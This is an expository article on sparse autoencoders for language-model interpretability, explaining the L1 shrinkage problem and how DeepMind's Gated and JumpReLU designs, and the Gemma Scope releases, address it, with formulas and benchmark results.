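# Gated and JumpReLU Sparse Autoencoders from Google DeepMind's Interpretability Team

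## Sparse autoencoders and the shrinkage problem

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, train SAEs on language models in the hope that each direction will represent something a person can recognise, such as text in Arabic script. In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind published two new designs, the Gated SAE and the JumpReLU SAE. Both address a fault in the standard training method that made SAEs underestimate how strongly each direction was present.

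### Why researchers decompose activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes an activation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers can study one of these numbers, called a neuron, by looking at the text that makes it large, but that text often has nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

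According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can store far more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, so that each neuron plays a small part in many concepts. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. The overlaps between these directions do little harm if only a few concepts are present at a time. In autumn 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used SAEs to look for these directions, as did Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. An SAE has to compute a long list of values from a shorter one, which is feasible only because nearly all the values on the long list should be zero.

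Polysemantic neurons alone are not enough to conclude that a model uses superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive concepts, each of which predicts a different next token. The model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for one concept and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two, so training favours a polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

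The doubts went further in 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main role when positive and negative activations are counted separately, and rejected superposition as the explanation for the best-known early examples of polysemantic neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found a single dominant role for most neurons in a related model, though some were polysemantic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons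 were as good a basis as SAEs even on sparsity, which SAEs are designed to provide.

These results weaken the case for SAEs in the parts of a model that have neurons. They are less relevant to the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Cunningham and colleagues see little reason to expect concepts to line up with single coordinates there. SAEs could also be useful even if the superposition hypothesis is wrong. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would still help people study a model.

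### The standard design of 2023

Write x for an activation, a vector of n numbers. The SAE has M dictionary entries, or latents (the methods papers of 2024 call them "features"), and M is usually much larger than n. Bricken and colleagues, working on a layer of 512 neurons, trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. Their SAE has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

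x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder first subtracts b_dec, a learned centre point for the activations. Each of the M rows of the matrix W_enc acts as a detector for one latent, and its dot product with the centred activation is large when the two point the same way. Adding the latent's entry in the bias b_enc gives its pre-activation. ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so f(x) is a list of M non-negative values, and a latent fires when its value is above zero.

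The decoder computes the reconstruction x̂ by multiplying each latent's direction by its value and adding the results to the centre point. The direction for latent i, dᵢ, is column i of W_dec. Since most values are zero, only a few directions contribute.

Cunningham and colleagues used one matrix for both steps, with the decoder as the transpose of the encoder. This halves the memory but assumes that the best direction for detecting a concept is also the best one for reconstructing it. That assumption did not hold when Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, replicated the Anthropic results on a different one-layer model. The encoder and decoder directions of a typical latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions. Nanda's explanation was that an encoder direction has to avoid responding to similar concepts, while a decoder direction only has to represent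 its own concept.

The SAE learns all its weights by minimising a loss over a very large number of activations (8 billion in the Anthropic work):

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher chooses. A higher λ gives a sparser SAE and a worse reconstruction.

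The method finds recognisable directions. One latent in the Anthropic dictionary responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. No single neuron matched it; the most closely correlated neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write explanations of latents and tested how well the explanations predicted the latents' firing. The latents scored better than neurons and directions from several classical decompositions, although the advantage faded towards the model's last layers.

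### Why L1 stands in for a count

Researchers use the L1 penalty as a substitute for L0, the number of nonzero entries in f(x). L0 directly measures how many latents are active, which is what they want to keep small, but gradient descent can't minimize L0 directly. It adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change would affect the loss, and moving a latent from 0.80 to 0.79 doesn't change the count. The slope of L0 is zero everywhere except at the point where a latent switches on or off, where it is undefined. L1 has a usable slope because reducing any active latent lowers the penalty by λ times the reduction, all the way down to zero.

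L1 also tracks sparsity fairly well, provided that all the directions have the same length. Suppose an activation lies at distance 5 from the centre point. One latent whose unit-length direction points straight at it can reconstruct it with a value of 5, giving an L1 penalty of 5. Two latents with perpendicular directions might need values of 3 and 4, giving a penalty of 7. The penalty therefore favours directions that match the activations closely. But it depends on the size of the values as well as the number of active latents, so one latent at 5 has a larger penalty than four latents at 1.

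Without a constraint on the length of the decoder columns, training could shrink the sparsity penalty almost to nothing without making any activation sparser. If a latent's encoder weights and bias are divided by ten and its decoder column is multiplied by ten, the same latents fire on the same tokens and the output is identical, but that latent's contribution to the penalty falls to a tenth. Bricken and colleagues therefore hold every column of W_dec at length one. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a later alternative from Conerly and colleagues, who multiply each latent's value by the length of its column inside the penalty, so that rescaling does not reduce the penalty.

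### How the penalty shrinks values

Consider a single latent on a single input, with a decoder column of length one and no other latent active. Let a be the correct value, the one that would rebuild the activation perfectly, and f the value the encoder gives. The loss is

(a − f)² + λf

Its slope with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ, which equals zero at

f = a − λ/2

With a = 1 and λ = 1, the case that Rajamanoharan and colleagues use as their illustration in the Gated SAE paper, the best value is 1/2. The correct value costs 0 + 1 = 1, while 1/2 costs 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. A perfect reconstruction was available, and it scores worse than one that is half the right size. This systematic underestimation is shrinkage. (Some implementations average the squared error over the n entries of the activation instead of adding it up, and the amount lost is then λn/2.)

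The subtraction is the same whatever the value of a. With λ = 1, a latent that should be 10 comes out at 9.5, which hardly matters, but one that should be 1 loses half its value, and any that should be 0.5 or below becomes zero. Shrinking the latents that survive doesn't reduce L0, since a latent at 0.5 adds one to L0 just as a latent at 1 does. Statisticians have long known the same effect from the lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), a form of regression with an L1 penalty on its coefficients.

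A gentler penalty would not remove the whole problem, because part of it comes from the ReLU. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this in the JumpReLU paper with a latent whose pre-activation is high when its concept is present and low, but not always negative, when the concept is absent. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the pre-activation ranges from 1 to 3 when the concept is present, matching the correct values, and from −0.5 to 0.5 when it is absent. The ReLU passes every positive value, so the latent fires falsely on many tokens and L0 rises. Lowering the encoder bias by 0.5 stops the false firings but also lowers every correct value by 0.5. Scaling up the encoder's output by a third then restores 2 correctly, but 1 becomes 0.67 and 3 becomes 3.33.

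The Arabic latent has a similar profile. When its value is above 5, 98% of the tokens are in Arabic script, but when it is barely active, only 25% are. Some of those weak activations may have a cause that a test for script would miss, but a latent is clearly least reliable when it is weakly active. A ReLU encoder can't discard weak activations without also changing the stronger ones. Both DeepMind designs make this possible, the Gated SAE with a separate gate and the JumpReLU SAE with a learned threshold.

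### Measuring sparsity and fidelity

To compare designs, researchers need one number for sparsity and at least one for reconstruction fidelity. They measure sparsity with L0, averaged over many inputs. An L0 of 50 means that an average of 50 latents fire per token, and lower is sparser. L0 doesn't work as a training signal because it has no useful slope, but scoring doesn't require one.

The simplest measure of fidelity is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the SAE's mean squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. A value of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than that guess. But a small error in the vector can affect the language model a lot or hardly at all, so researchers also test the SAE inside the model. They replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers as usual, and record the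 model's cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the token that comes next. The delta LM loss is the increase in this loss compared with the unmodified model.

Loss recovered puts the same rise on a percentage scale. The comparison is with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

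Loss recovered is 0% for an SAE that outputs only zeros and 100% for a perfect one. Suppose the normal loss is 2.0 and the SAE raises it to 2.1, a delta LM loss of 0.1. If zeros would raise the loss to 7.0, loss recovered is 98%; if they would raise it only to 3.0, it is 90%. The same increase in loss can therefore give different percentages at different places in a model, and a high percentage is easier to reach where zeros would raise the loss more. Bricken and colleagues regarded their own figure of this kind as an overestimate for that reason.

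An SAE can gain fidelity by using more active latents, so a single score isn't enough to compare designs. Researchers therefore train a series of SAEs of each design at different values of λ and plot fidelity against L0, which gives one curve per design. If one design has better fidelity at every L0 in the range, it is a Pareto improvement, and it needs fewer active latents to reach the same fidelity. The comparison is fair only if the designs have the same dictionary size or the same training compute. It also doesn't measure whether a person can interpret the latents, which researchers have to check separately.

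### Wright and Sharkey's repair

Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit Wright and Sharkey with drawing attention to shrinkage in SAEs. In early 2024 the pair trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on each of the six layers of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. For five of the layers, the reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the length of the original activations. Some of that gap may not be shrinkage, because Rajamanoharan and colleagues show in the Gated SAE paper that even an unbiased SAE produces reconstructions that are shorter on average (in mean square) than its inputs if it has any error.

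To correct shrinkage in a trained SAE, Wright and Sharkey inserted an adjustable scale factor for each latent between the encoder and the decoder, froze the encoder, and continued training without the sparsity penalty. Freezing the encoder matters because it determines which latents fire, and sparsity collapsed when they trained it too. Tuning the scale factors and the decoder together cut the squared error by about 9% and closed 24% of the gap in perplexity, a measure of prediction error derived from the cross-entropy loss, between the original model and the model with the SAE spliced in. Tuning the scale factors alone cut the error by 6% and closed 16% of the gap. The one-latent formula explains only part of these results. It implies that a latent's shrinkage doesn't depend on how often it fires, but the corrections varied with firing frequency about as strongly as with the size of the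 latents' values.

Rescaling an SAE's latents after training also can't fully undo the effects of the L1 penalty. The penalty shaped the encoder and decoder directions throughout training, and those directions may be worse than they could have been. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that retraining all of the SAE's weights without the penalty would not keep its latents sparse and interpretable, so some of the bias remains. Removing it requires changing how the SAE trains from the start.

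That work came from the interpretability team Neel Nanda led at Google DeepMind, where Rajamanoharan, Conmy and their six colleagues all worked. The team published the Gated SAE in April 2024 and the JumpReLU SAE in July. Later that year it released Gemma Scope, an open collection of JumpReLU SAEs.

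## How Gated SAEs separate detecting a latent from measuring it

The encoder of a standard SAE uses the same numbers to detect latents and to measure them. A value above zero means that a latent is on, and the size of the value measures how strongly the latent's direction is present. The L1 penalty helps with detection by keeping most latents off, but it biases the measurement. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore gave the Gated SAE separate paths for detection and measurement, and applied the penalty only to the detection path.

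### The gated encoder

Both paths start from the centred activation, x − b_dec:

π_gate = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

f_gate = 1 where π_gate > 0, and 0 elsewhere

f_mag = ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

f̃ = f_gate ⊙ f_mag

The gating path computes a pre-activation for each latent and converts it to a 1 or a 0. The magnitude path estimates the latent's size. Entry-by-entry multiplication, written ⊙, combines the two outputs, so a 1 leaves the size unchanged and a 0 sets it to zero. The decoder works as before.

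Two independent encoder matrices would make the whole SAE about 50% larger, so the team made both paths use the same directions. Each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate multiplied by exp(r_mag), where r_mag is a learned number for that latent and the exponential keeps the multiplier positive. The paths can differ only in scale and bias, and the design adds two learned numbers per latent to a standard SAE.

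### Training the gate

The obvious loss would be the reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of f_gate. That sum is simply the number of open gates, so like L0 it gives gradient descent no useful slope. The team used this loss instead:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂(f̃)‖² + λ‖ReLU(π_gate)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π_gate))‖²

The first term is the error of the SAE's actual output. The second is an L1 penalty on the positive gate pre-activations, which have a nonzero slope, unlike the step function. Training would fail with only these two terms. The step function stops the reconstruction error from influencing when a gate opens, so only the penalty would affect that, and the penalty falls to zero when every gate is closed. The third term, an auxiliary task, trains gates to open when their latents are needed. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the gate's positive pre-activations, and the error is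 large if a needed latent is off.

In the online discussion of the paper, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks pointed out that the second and third terms together are almost the standard SAE loss. The gating path is in effect an ordinary encoder, including its shrinkage, but the Gated SAE uses it only to decide whether each latent is on. Marks was uneasy about the auxiliary term because it rewards a reconstruction that nobody wants to use. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replied that L1 training was already known to produce encoders that detect which latents are on, even if they get the sizes wrong, and that better auxiliary tasks might well exist.

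The third term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the auxiliary error can't change the decoder's weights. The gate's values are too small, and a decoder trained with them would learn directions partly suited to shrunken values. The decoder directions, r_mag and b_mag are therefore trained only on the unpenalised reconstruction. The separation is not complete, though, because the two paths share their encoder directions, which the penalty still affects.

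Running the decoder twice adds 50% to the computation in each training step. Total training time usually grows by much less, because a lot of it is spent generating the language model's activations.

### Why the gate amounts to a threshold

With shared directions, the two paths reduce to a single encoder with a different activation function. Take one latent, leave out b_dec for simplicity, and write z for its pre-activation on the magnitude path:

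z = w_mag·x + b_mag, where w_mag = exp(r_mag)·w_gate

The gate opens when w_gate·x + b_gate > 0. Multiplying both sides by exp(r_mag), which is positive, gives w_mag·x + exp(r_mag)·b_gate > 0. Substituting z − b_mag for w_mag·x then gives

z > θ, where θ = b_mag − exp(r_mag)·b_gate

If θ is positive, the latent's value is z when z is above θ and zero otherwise, which is a JumpReLU. If θ is zero or below, the ReLU on the magnitude path alone determines when the latent is active, so it behaves like a standard ReLU latent.

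For example, let r_mag = 0, b_gate = −0.5 and b_mag = 0, so that θ = 0.5. If the dot product of the activation with the latent's direction is 0.4, the gate's pre-activation is −0.1, so the gate stays closed and the output is 0. If the dot product is 1.2, the gate's pre-activation is 0.7, so the gate opens and the output is 1.2. An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −0.5 outputs 0 and 0.7 for the same inputs. In the second case, the Gated SAE applies the L1 penalty to the gate's pre-activation of 0.7 but passes 1.2 to the decoder.

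A threshold still makes mistakes where signal and noise overlap. The paper's appendix gives a toy example in which the dot product averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 when a concept is absent, and averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is present. A threshold of 1 removes about 84% of the noise, loses about 2% of the real occurrences, and doesn't change the size of the values that pass.

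### Results at equal compute

The team trained both designs on three language models. In GELU-1L, a one-layer model, they used the neuron activations, as Bricken and colleagues had done. In Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, they used the residual stream, the outputs of the MLP layers (which contain the neurons) and the outputs of the attention layers (which move information between tokens). They sampled these at five depths in Pythia and four in Gemma. To make up for the extra compute needed to train Gated SAEs, they gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents, usually 196,608 against 131,072.

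Gated SAEs were a Pareto improvement in GELU-1L and at all 15 sites in Pythia-2.8B. In Gemma-7B they did better at all but one of the eight residual-stream and MLP sites. At many sites they needed about half the L0 for the same loss recovered. The results for layer 20 of Gemma-7B include three pairs of SAEs with closely matched fidelity:

| Site | Design | L0 | Loss recovered | Delta LM loss | γ |
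|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Standard | 27.8 | 97.15% | 0.486 | 0.879 |
| Residual stream | Gated | 12.3 | 97.14% | 0.487 | 0.997 |
| MLP output | Standard | 56.8 | 87.23% | 0.019 | 0.894 |
| MLP output | Gated | 24.4 | 87.81% | 0.018 | 1.004 |
| Attention output | Standard | 25.1 | 82.96% | 0.005 | 0.786 |
| Attention output | Gated | 10.1 | 84.01% | 0.005 | 0.997 |

The residual-stream SAEs have the highest loss-recovered percentages, yet they do by far the most damage to the model's predictions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) also criticises this weakness in the loss-recovered metric. The weakness doesn't affect which design is better at a given site, because both scores there have the same baseline.

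Dead latents, which almost never fire, are a bigger complication. In the residual stream at layer 27 of Gemma-7B, only 1 to 3% of the standard SAEs' latents were alive, compared with 29 to 34% for the Gated SAEs. The standard SAEs recovered at most 62% of the loss there and the Gated SAEs 82 to 90%, but much of that gap may reflect failed training runs. The pairs in the table are more convincing, since each of the six SAEs had at least 88% of its latents alive. The attention outputs at layer 27 aren't useful for judging fidelity, because one standard SAE there recovered 121% of the loss with an L0 of nearly zero. The team found that the SAE's training text differed from Gemma's training text, and that replacing the attention output at this site with its average lowered the model's loss.

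### Checking that shrinkage has gone

The last column of the table is the relative reconstruction bias, γ. It is the number by which to divide all of an SAE's reconstructions to make their squared error as small as possible:

γ = E[‖x̂‖²] / E[x̂·x]

E stands for the average over many activations. An unbiased SAE has a γ of 1, and one whose reconstructions are always half the right size has a γ of 1/2. The formula in the paper's first version gave 1/√3 in the second case. Marks noticed the mistake, and the team corrected the formula and redrew the graph, which supported the same conclusion.

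In GELU-1L, γ stayed close to 1 for Gated SAEs at every sparsity tested. For standard SAEs, it was below 1 and fell further as λ increased, consistent with the shrinkage formula. Pythia-2.8B showed the same pattern. In a few Gemma-7B runs with a weak penalty, γ was instead too high, exceeding 2 for one Gated and one standard SAE.

### Are the latents as readable?

The team ran a blinded rating study to check whether better reconstruction made the latents harder to interpret. Five people rated 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B, half from each design. The raters saw the latents in random order without knowing which SAE, site or layer each came from, but a software problem meant they rated Gemma's attention latents separately. They tried to write an explanation for each latent, then answered "Yes" (scored 2), "Maybe" (1) or "No" (0) to whether it was interpretable.

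Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26. A test of whether they were more interpretable gave p = .060, just short of the usual significance threshold. Nearly all the difference came from MLP outputs, where it was 0.40, compared with 0.05 for attention outputs and −0.07 for the residual stream. The results make it unlikely that gating makes latents much less interpretable, but they are not enough to establish an improvement.

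In the NeurIPS version of the paper, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues disclose that every rater was a co-author or a colleague of one. They also concede that a latent's readability may be only weakly related to whether it matters to the model's computation or helps with a practical task. The ratings were also poorly matched to the design, because raters concentrated on the text that activated a latent most strongly, while the gate makes the most difference to weak activations.

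### Where the improvement comes from

The team changed one part of the design at a time on GELU-1L to see which parts mattered. Letting the auxiliary task update the decoder made the results worse, which supports the reason for freezing it. Removing r_mag, so that the two paths could differ only in their biases, made the results slightly worse. So did giving the paths entirely separate directions, even though this allows everything the shared version does and more.

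The most informative experiment, "baseline + rescale and shift", tests whether fixing shrinkage is enough. The team trained a standard SAE, froze it, and used its encoder as the gate. They then learned only r_mag and b_mag, which correct the size of each active latent without changing the dictionary or the choice of latents. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap between the standard SAE and a Gated SAE with the same number of latents. Most of the gain must therefore come from better encoder or decoder directions. This is direct evidence that repairs made after training, such as Wright and Sharkey's, are limited.

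To compare the dictionaries on their own, the team discarded the encoders and used gradient pursuit, a search algorithm that looks for a good small set of latents for each activation. Gated dictionaries were slightly better at most sparsity levels, and the best standard dictionary, from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, was nearly as good as the best gated one, from an SAE with an L0 of about 20. A standard SAE trained at an L0 of 100 provided better directions for a ten-latent reconstruction than one trained at an L0 of 10, so a strong L1 penalty seems to damage the dictionary itself. The Gated SAE's encoder also came much closer to the search algorithm's results than the standard encoder did. Much of the Gated SAE's advantage therefore seems to come from how well its encoder picks latents.

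### Objections from the team

Rajamanoharan and colleagues raise the possibility that a simpler fix, deleting a standard SAE's weakest activations after training, would achieve some of the same gain. Standard SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents, each of which adds one to L0 but contributes very little to the reconstruction. The rescale-and-shift experiment didn't test this fix, because it kept every latent that the standard SAE had switched on.

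The step function also causes errors in methods that use gradients to trace causes inside a model. One of them, integrated gradients, estimates the effect of a change by adding up the slope along a path from one input to another. In the earlier example, raising the dot product from 0 to 1.2 raises the latent's value by 1.2. The slope is 0 up to the threshold of 0.5 and 1 after it, so the method gives 0.7. The missing 0.5 is the jump at the threshold, which the slope doesn't capture. Marks suggested that taking enough small steps would keep the error low, but the team replied that any method that uses only derivatives misses the jump. They expected the same problem with attribution patching, which needs less compute because it uses the slope at a single point.

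### Taggart's parallel design

Taggart (2024) independently developed a similar activation function in *ProLU*. ProLU takes a latent's dot product m and a bias b, and outputs m if both m and m + b are positive, and zero otherwise. The bias therefore sets a threshold without changing the values that pass it. The worked example above, with its threshold of 0.5, is a ProLU with a bias of −0.5. TRec, an activation function from a decade earlier, used the same idea but without a separate learned threshold for each unit.

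Taggart's method had no gating path to train the threshold. Since the true gradient for b is zero, Taggart tried replacing it with two invented gradients, and kept the L1 penalty on the latents' values. In tests on layer 6 of GPT-2, ProLU with an L1 penalty gave the best results at L0 below 25. Taggart was unsure why, but suspected that the invented gradients might happen to push training towards a lower L0.

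Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that Gated SAEs outperformed ProLU SAEs in a comparison with 32,768 latents. Their own TopK design was about level with Gated SAEs and beat both ReLU and ProLU SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues cited this result when they left ProLU out of their tests of the JumpReLU SAE. Like ProLU, JumpReLU learns its thresholds without a gating path, but it drops the L1 penalty.

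## How JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold, and their use in Gemma Scope

The JumpReLU SAE has the same kind of encoder as a Gated SAE with shared directions, but it learns each threshold directly instead of through a gating path. Every latent has one extra parameter, a positive threshold θ. Pre-activations above θ pass unchanged and the rest become zero:

f(x) = JumpReLU_θ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder doesn't change. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the SAE on the squared error plus λ times the number of active latents:

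L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

An active latent adds λ to this loss whether its value is 1 or 10, so shrinking the value does not reduce the sparsity penalty. The loss needs no auxiliary term, and each training step runs the decoder only once.

### Why a threshold can learn from a count

The threshold has the same problem as L0, because a small change to it usually doesn't change the loss on a single token. For example, if a latent has a threshold of 0.5 and its pre-activation on a token is 0.7, raising the threshold to 0.501 leaves the latent on with the same value, so the loss on that token stays the same.

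Training, however, aims to minimise the average loss over many tokens. Suppose the pre-activation lies between 0.500 and 0.501 on 200 tokens out of a million. Raising the threshold from 0.500 to 0.501 switches the latent off on those 200 tokens, and raising it half as far switches the latent off on about 100. The average loss therefore changes smoothly with the threshold, although the loss on any single token changes only in jumps.

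Raising the threshold reduces the loss only if λ is large enough. This example uses the same assumptions as the shrinkage example: the latent's decoder column has length one, no other latent is active, and the pre-activation equals the correct value. On each of the 200 tokens, raising the threshold changes the latent's activation from about 0.5 to zero, which adds about 0.25 to the token's squared error and removes λ from its sparsity penalty. The total loss therefore rises if λ is 0.1 and falls if λ is 0.4.

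Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the general slope of the average loss for latent i, whose pre-activation is πᵢ:

∂E[L]/∂θᵢ = (E[Iᵢ | πᵢ = θᵢ] − λ) · pᵢ(θᵢ)

Iᵢ = 2θᵢ dᵢ·(x − x̂)

pᵢ(θᵢ) is the probability density of the pre-activation at the threshold, which determines what fraction of tokens a small change in the threshold affects. In the example it is 0.2, since moving the threshold by 0.001 affects a fraction 0.0002 of tokens. E[Iᵢ | πᵢ = θᵢ] is the average increase in squared error from switching the latent off on a token at the threshold, and λ is the decrease in the sparsity penalty from having one fewer active latent.

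With a single latent, the average of I is θ². This is because the formula treats a latent exactly at its threshold as half on, so the reconstruction falls short by θ/2, and 2θ · θ/2 = θ². The slope is then (θ² − λ)p(θ), which is negative when θ is below √λ and positive when θ is above it. Gradient descent therefore moves the threshold toward √λ, where it settles.

Comparing the losses directly gives the same rule. Keeping a value a adds λ to the loss and dropping it adds a², so keeping it gives a lower loss when a² exceeds λ. With λ = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5. A correct value of 0.4 becomes zero, while 1.2 is unchanged. An L1 penalty with the same λ would keep both values but shrink them to 0.275 and 1.075. In a real SAE, other latents also affect the reconstruction error, so a threshold settles where the average of I equals λ, and this threshold may not be exactly √λ.

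### Estimating the slope from a narrow window

Training has to estimate this slope from batches of 4,096 activations. The team does so with a straight-through estimator (STE), a substitute gradient for a function whose true gradient is zero or undefined. The SAE computes its output and its loss with the real jumps. Only when the training software works backwards to find the gradients does it treat each jump as a steep ramp of width ε centred on the threshold. For a batch of N activations, the result is

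slope ≈ (1/Nε) Σ (Iᵢ(x) − λ)

where the sum includes only activations whose pre-activation lies within ε/2 of θᵢ. Counting the examples in a narrow window is a standard way to estimate a probability density, known as kernel density estimation. The substitute gradient is therefore an estimate of a real quantity, the slope of the average loss, which gives it a firmer basis than ProLU's invented gradients.

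Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report in *Gemma Scope* that a large ε gives SAEs good sparsity but worse fidelity than they could have. If ε is too small, the estimates are so noisy that the thresholds fail to train and the SAE doesn't become sparse. The team chose 0.001, after scaling the activations to a mean squared length of one.

That window is so narrow that, at the density in the example above, fewer than one token per batch would fall inside it on average. In the online discussion of its announcement, *JumpReLU SAEs + Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs* (2024), the team confirmed that hardly any activations fall in the window, even for the most frequent latents. It said training still works because each step moves the threshold only slightly, so the noise averages out over many steps. Larger batches didn't help much.

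The team applies the substitute gradient only to the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights learn only from the reconstruction error, so only the thresholds keep the SAE sparse. Applying substitute gradients to the other weights too worked less well.

### Comparison with Gated and TopK SAEs

Gao and colleagues had avoided shrinkage with their TopK SAE, which keeps the K largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. It trains without a sparsity penalty, using an auxiliary loss only to revive dead latents. To check for shrinkage, they fixed the choice of active latents in trained SAEs and searched for better values. The values tended to rise in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. Using the better values closed only part of the gap between the two designs, as rescaling had done for standard and Gated SAEs.

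TopK makes sparsity easy to set, but Gao and colleagues concede that using exactly K latents on every token is probably not ideal. A JumpReLU SAE can use 20 latents on one token and 90 on another. It also applies a threshold to each latent separately, whereas TopK has to find the largest pre-activations in the whole dictionary.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. They trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at layers 9, 20 and 31, using 8 billion tokens for each SAE. At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently had a lower delta LM loss than Gated SAEs, and they matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs.

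The L0 penalty is a likely explanation for JumpReLU SAEs' lead over Gated SAEs. A team member recalled in the online discussion that replacing it with L1 made the trade-off worse, leaving the SAEs not significantly better than Gated ones. Dead latents don't explain the lead. About 40% of latents were dead in the original Gated SAEs at layer 20, but the team also trained Gated SAEs with a modified penalty that avoided the problem, and their fidelity was similar.

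Five people rated the interpretability of latents from 81 SAEs, nine for each combination of layer and site. Each person rated one latent per SAE, for a total of 405 ratings, without knowing which design it came from. They saw text from across each latent's full range of activation strengths. The three designs had similar scores, although with 135 ratings per design the study could have missed a small difference.

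An automated test, similar to the one Cunningham and colleagues used, covered 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. The language model Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each latent and used it to predict the latent's activations. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. JumpReLU latents scored slightly higher on average than Gated ones, but scores varied widely within each design. Latents from a randomly initialised SAE scored much lower than those from trained SAEs but still clearly above zero, so a positive score alone is not evidence that training has found a concept. The test was also fairly lenient, because Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same text it had used to write the explanations.

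JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more high-frequency latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, than Gated SAEs did. These latents tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary even in the least sparse SAEs, but in a dictionary of 131,072 latents that share is about 79 latents, enough to add at least about 8 to the average L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues raised the possibility that Gated SAEs are already close to the best fidelity attainable without such latents. In that case, removing them from a JumpReLU SAE would eliminate much of its advantage in fidelity.

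The DeepMind team called JumpReLU SAEs a "mild improvement" over existing methods, partly because they take less compute to train. The team's published comparison covers only one language model, although preliminary experiments on the Pythia models gave very similar results.

### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024 and published the paper in August. Training SAEs on every layer of a modern model was too expensive for most outside researchers, and some of the largest existing SAEs were for proprietary models. Lieberum and colleagues wanted SAEs throughout the model because tracing a computation requires them at every step. They chose JumpReLU because it gave slightly better fidelity and let the number of active latents vary between tokens.

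The main release has more than 400 SAEs, covering all three sites at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. There are more than 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. Their dictionaries range from about 16,000 to a million latents, and each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used over 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3. The release post *Gemma Scope* (Google DeepMind, 2024) put the project's compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. The team also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, because keeping them on disk for weeks was at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them once.

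The Gemma Scope SAEs worked almost as well on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B as SAEs trained on that version. On the chat model's own responses, they raised its prediction loss only slightly more than the chat-trained SAEs did. The Gemma Scope SAEs did worst on a multilingual dataset, probably because their training text was mostly English.

One remaining problem was a cluster of latents that activated very frequently. Another was that wider SAEs, although they reconstructed activations better, did not always use the extra latents for new concepts. Sometimes they split a latent from a smaller SAE into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. The team released SAEs of increasing width at one layer each of the 2B and 9B models so that others could study feature splitting.

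### The new recipe in Gemma Scope 2

On 19 December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It still uses JumpReLU, but McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe a different sparsity penalty:

λ · (2/L*) · (‖f(x)‖₀ − L*)²

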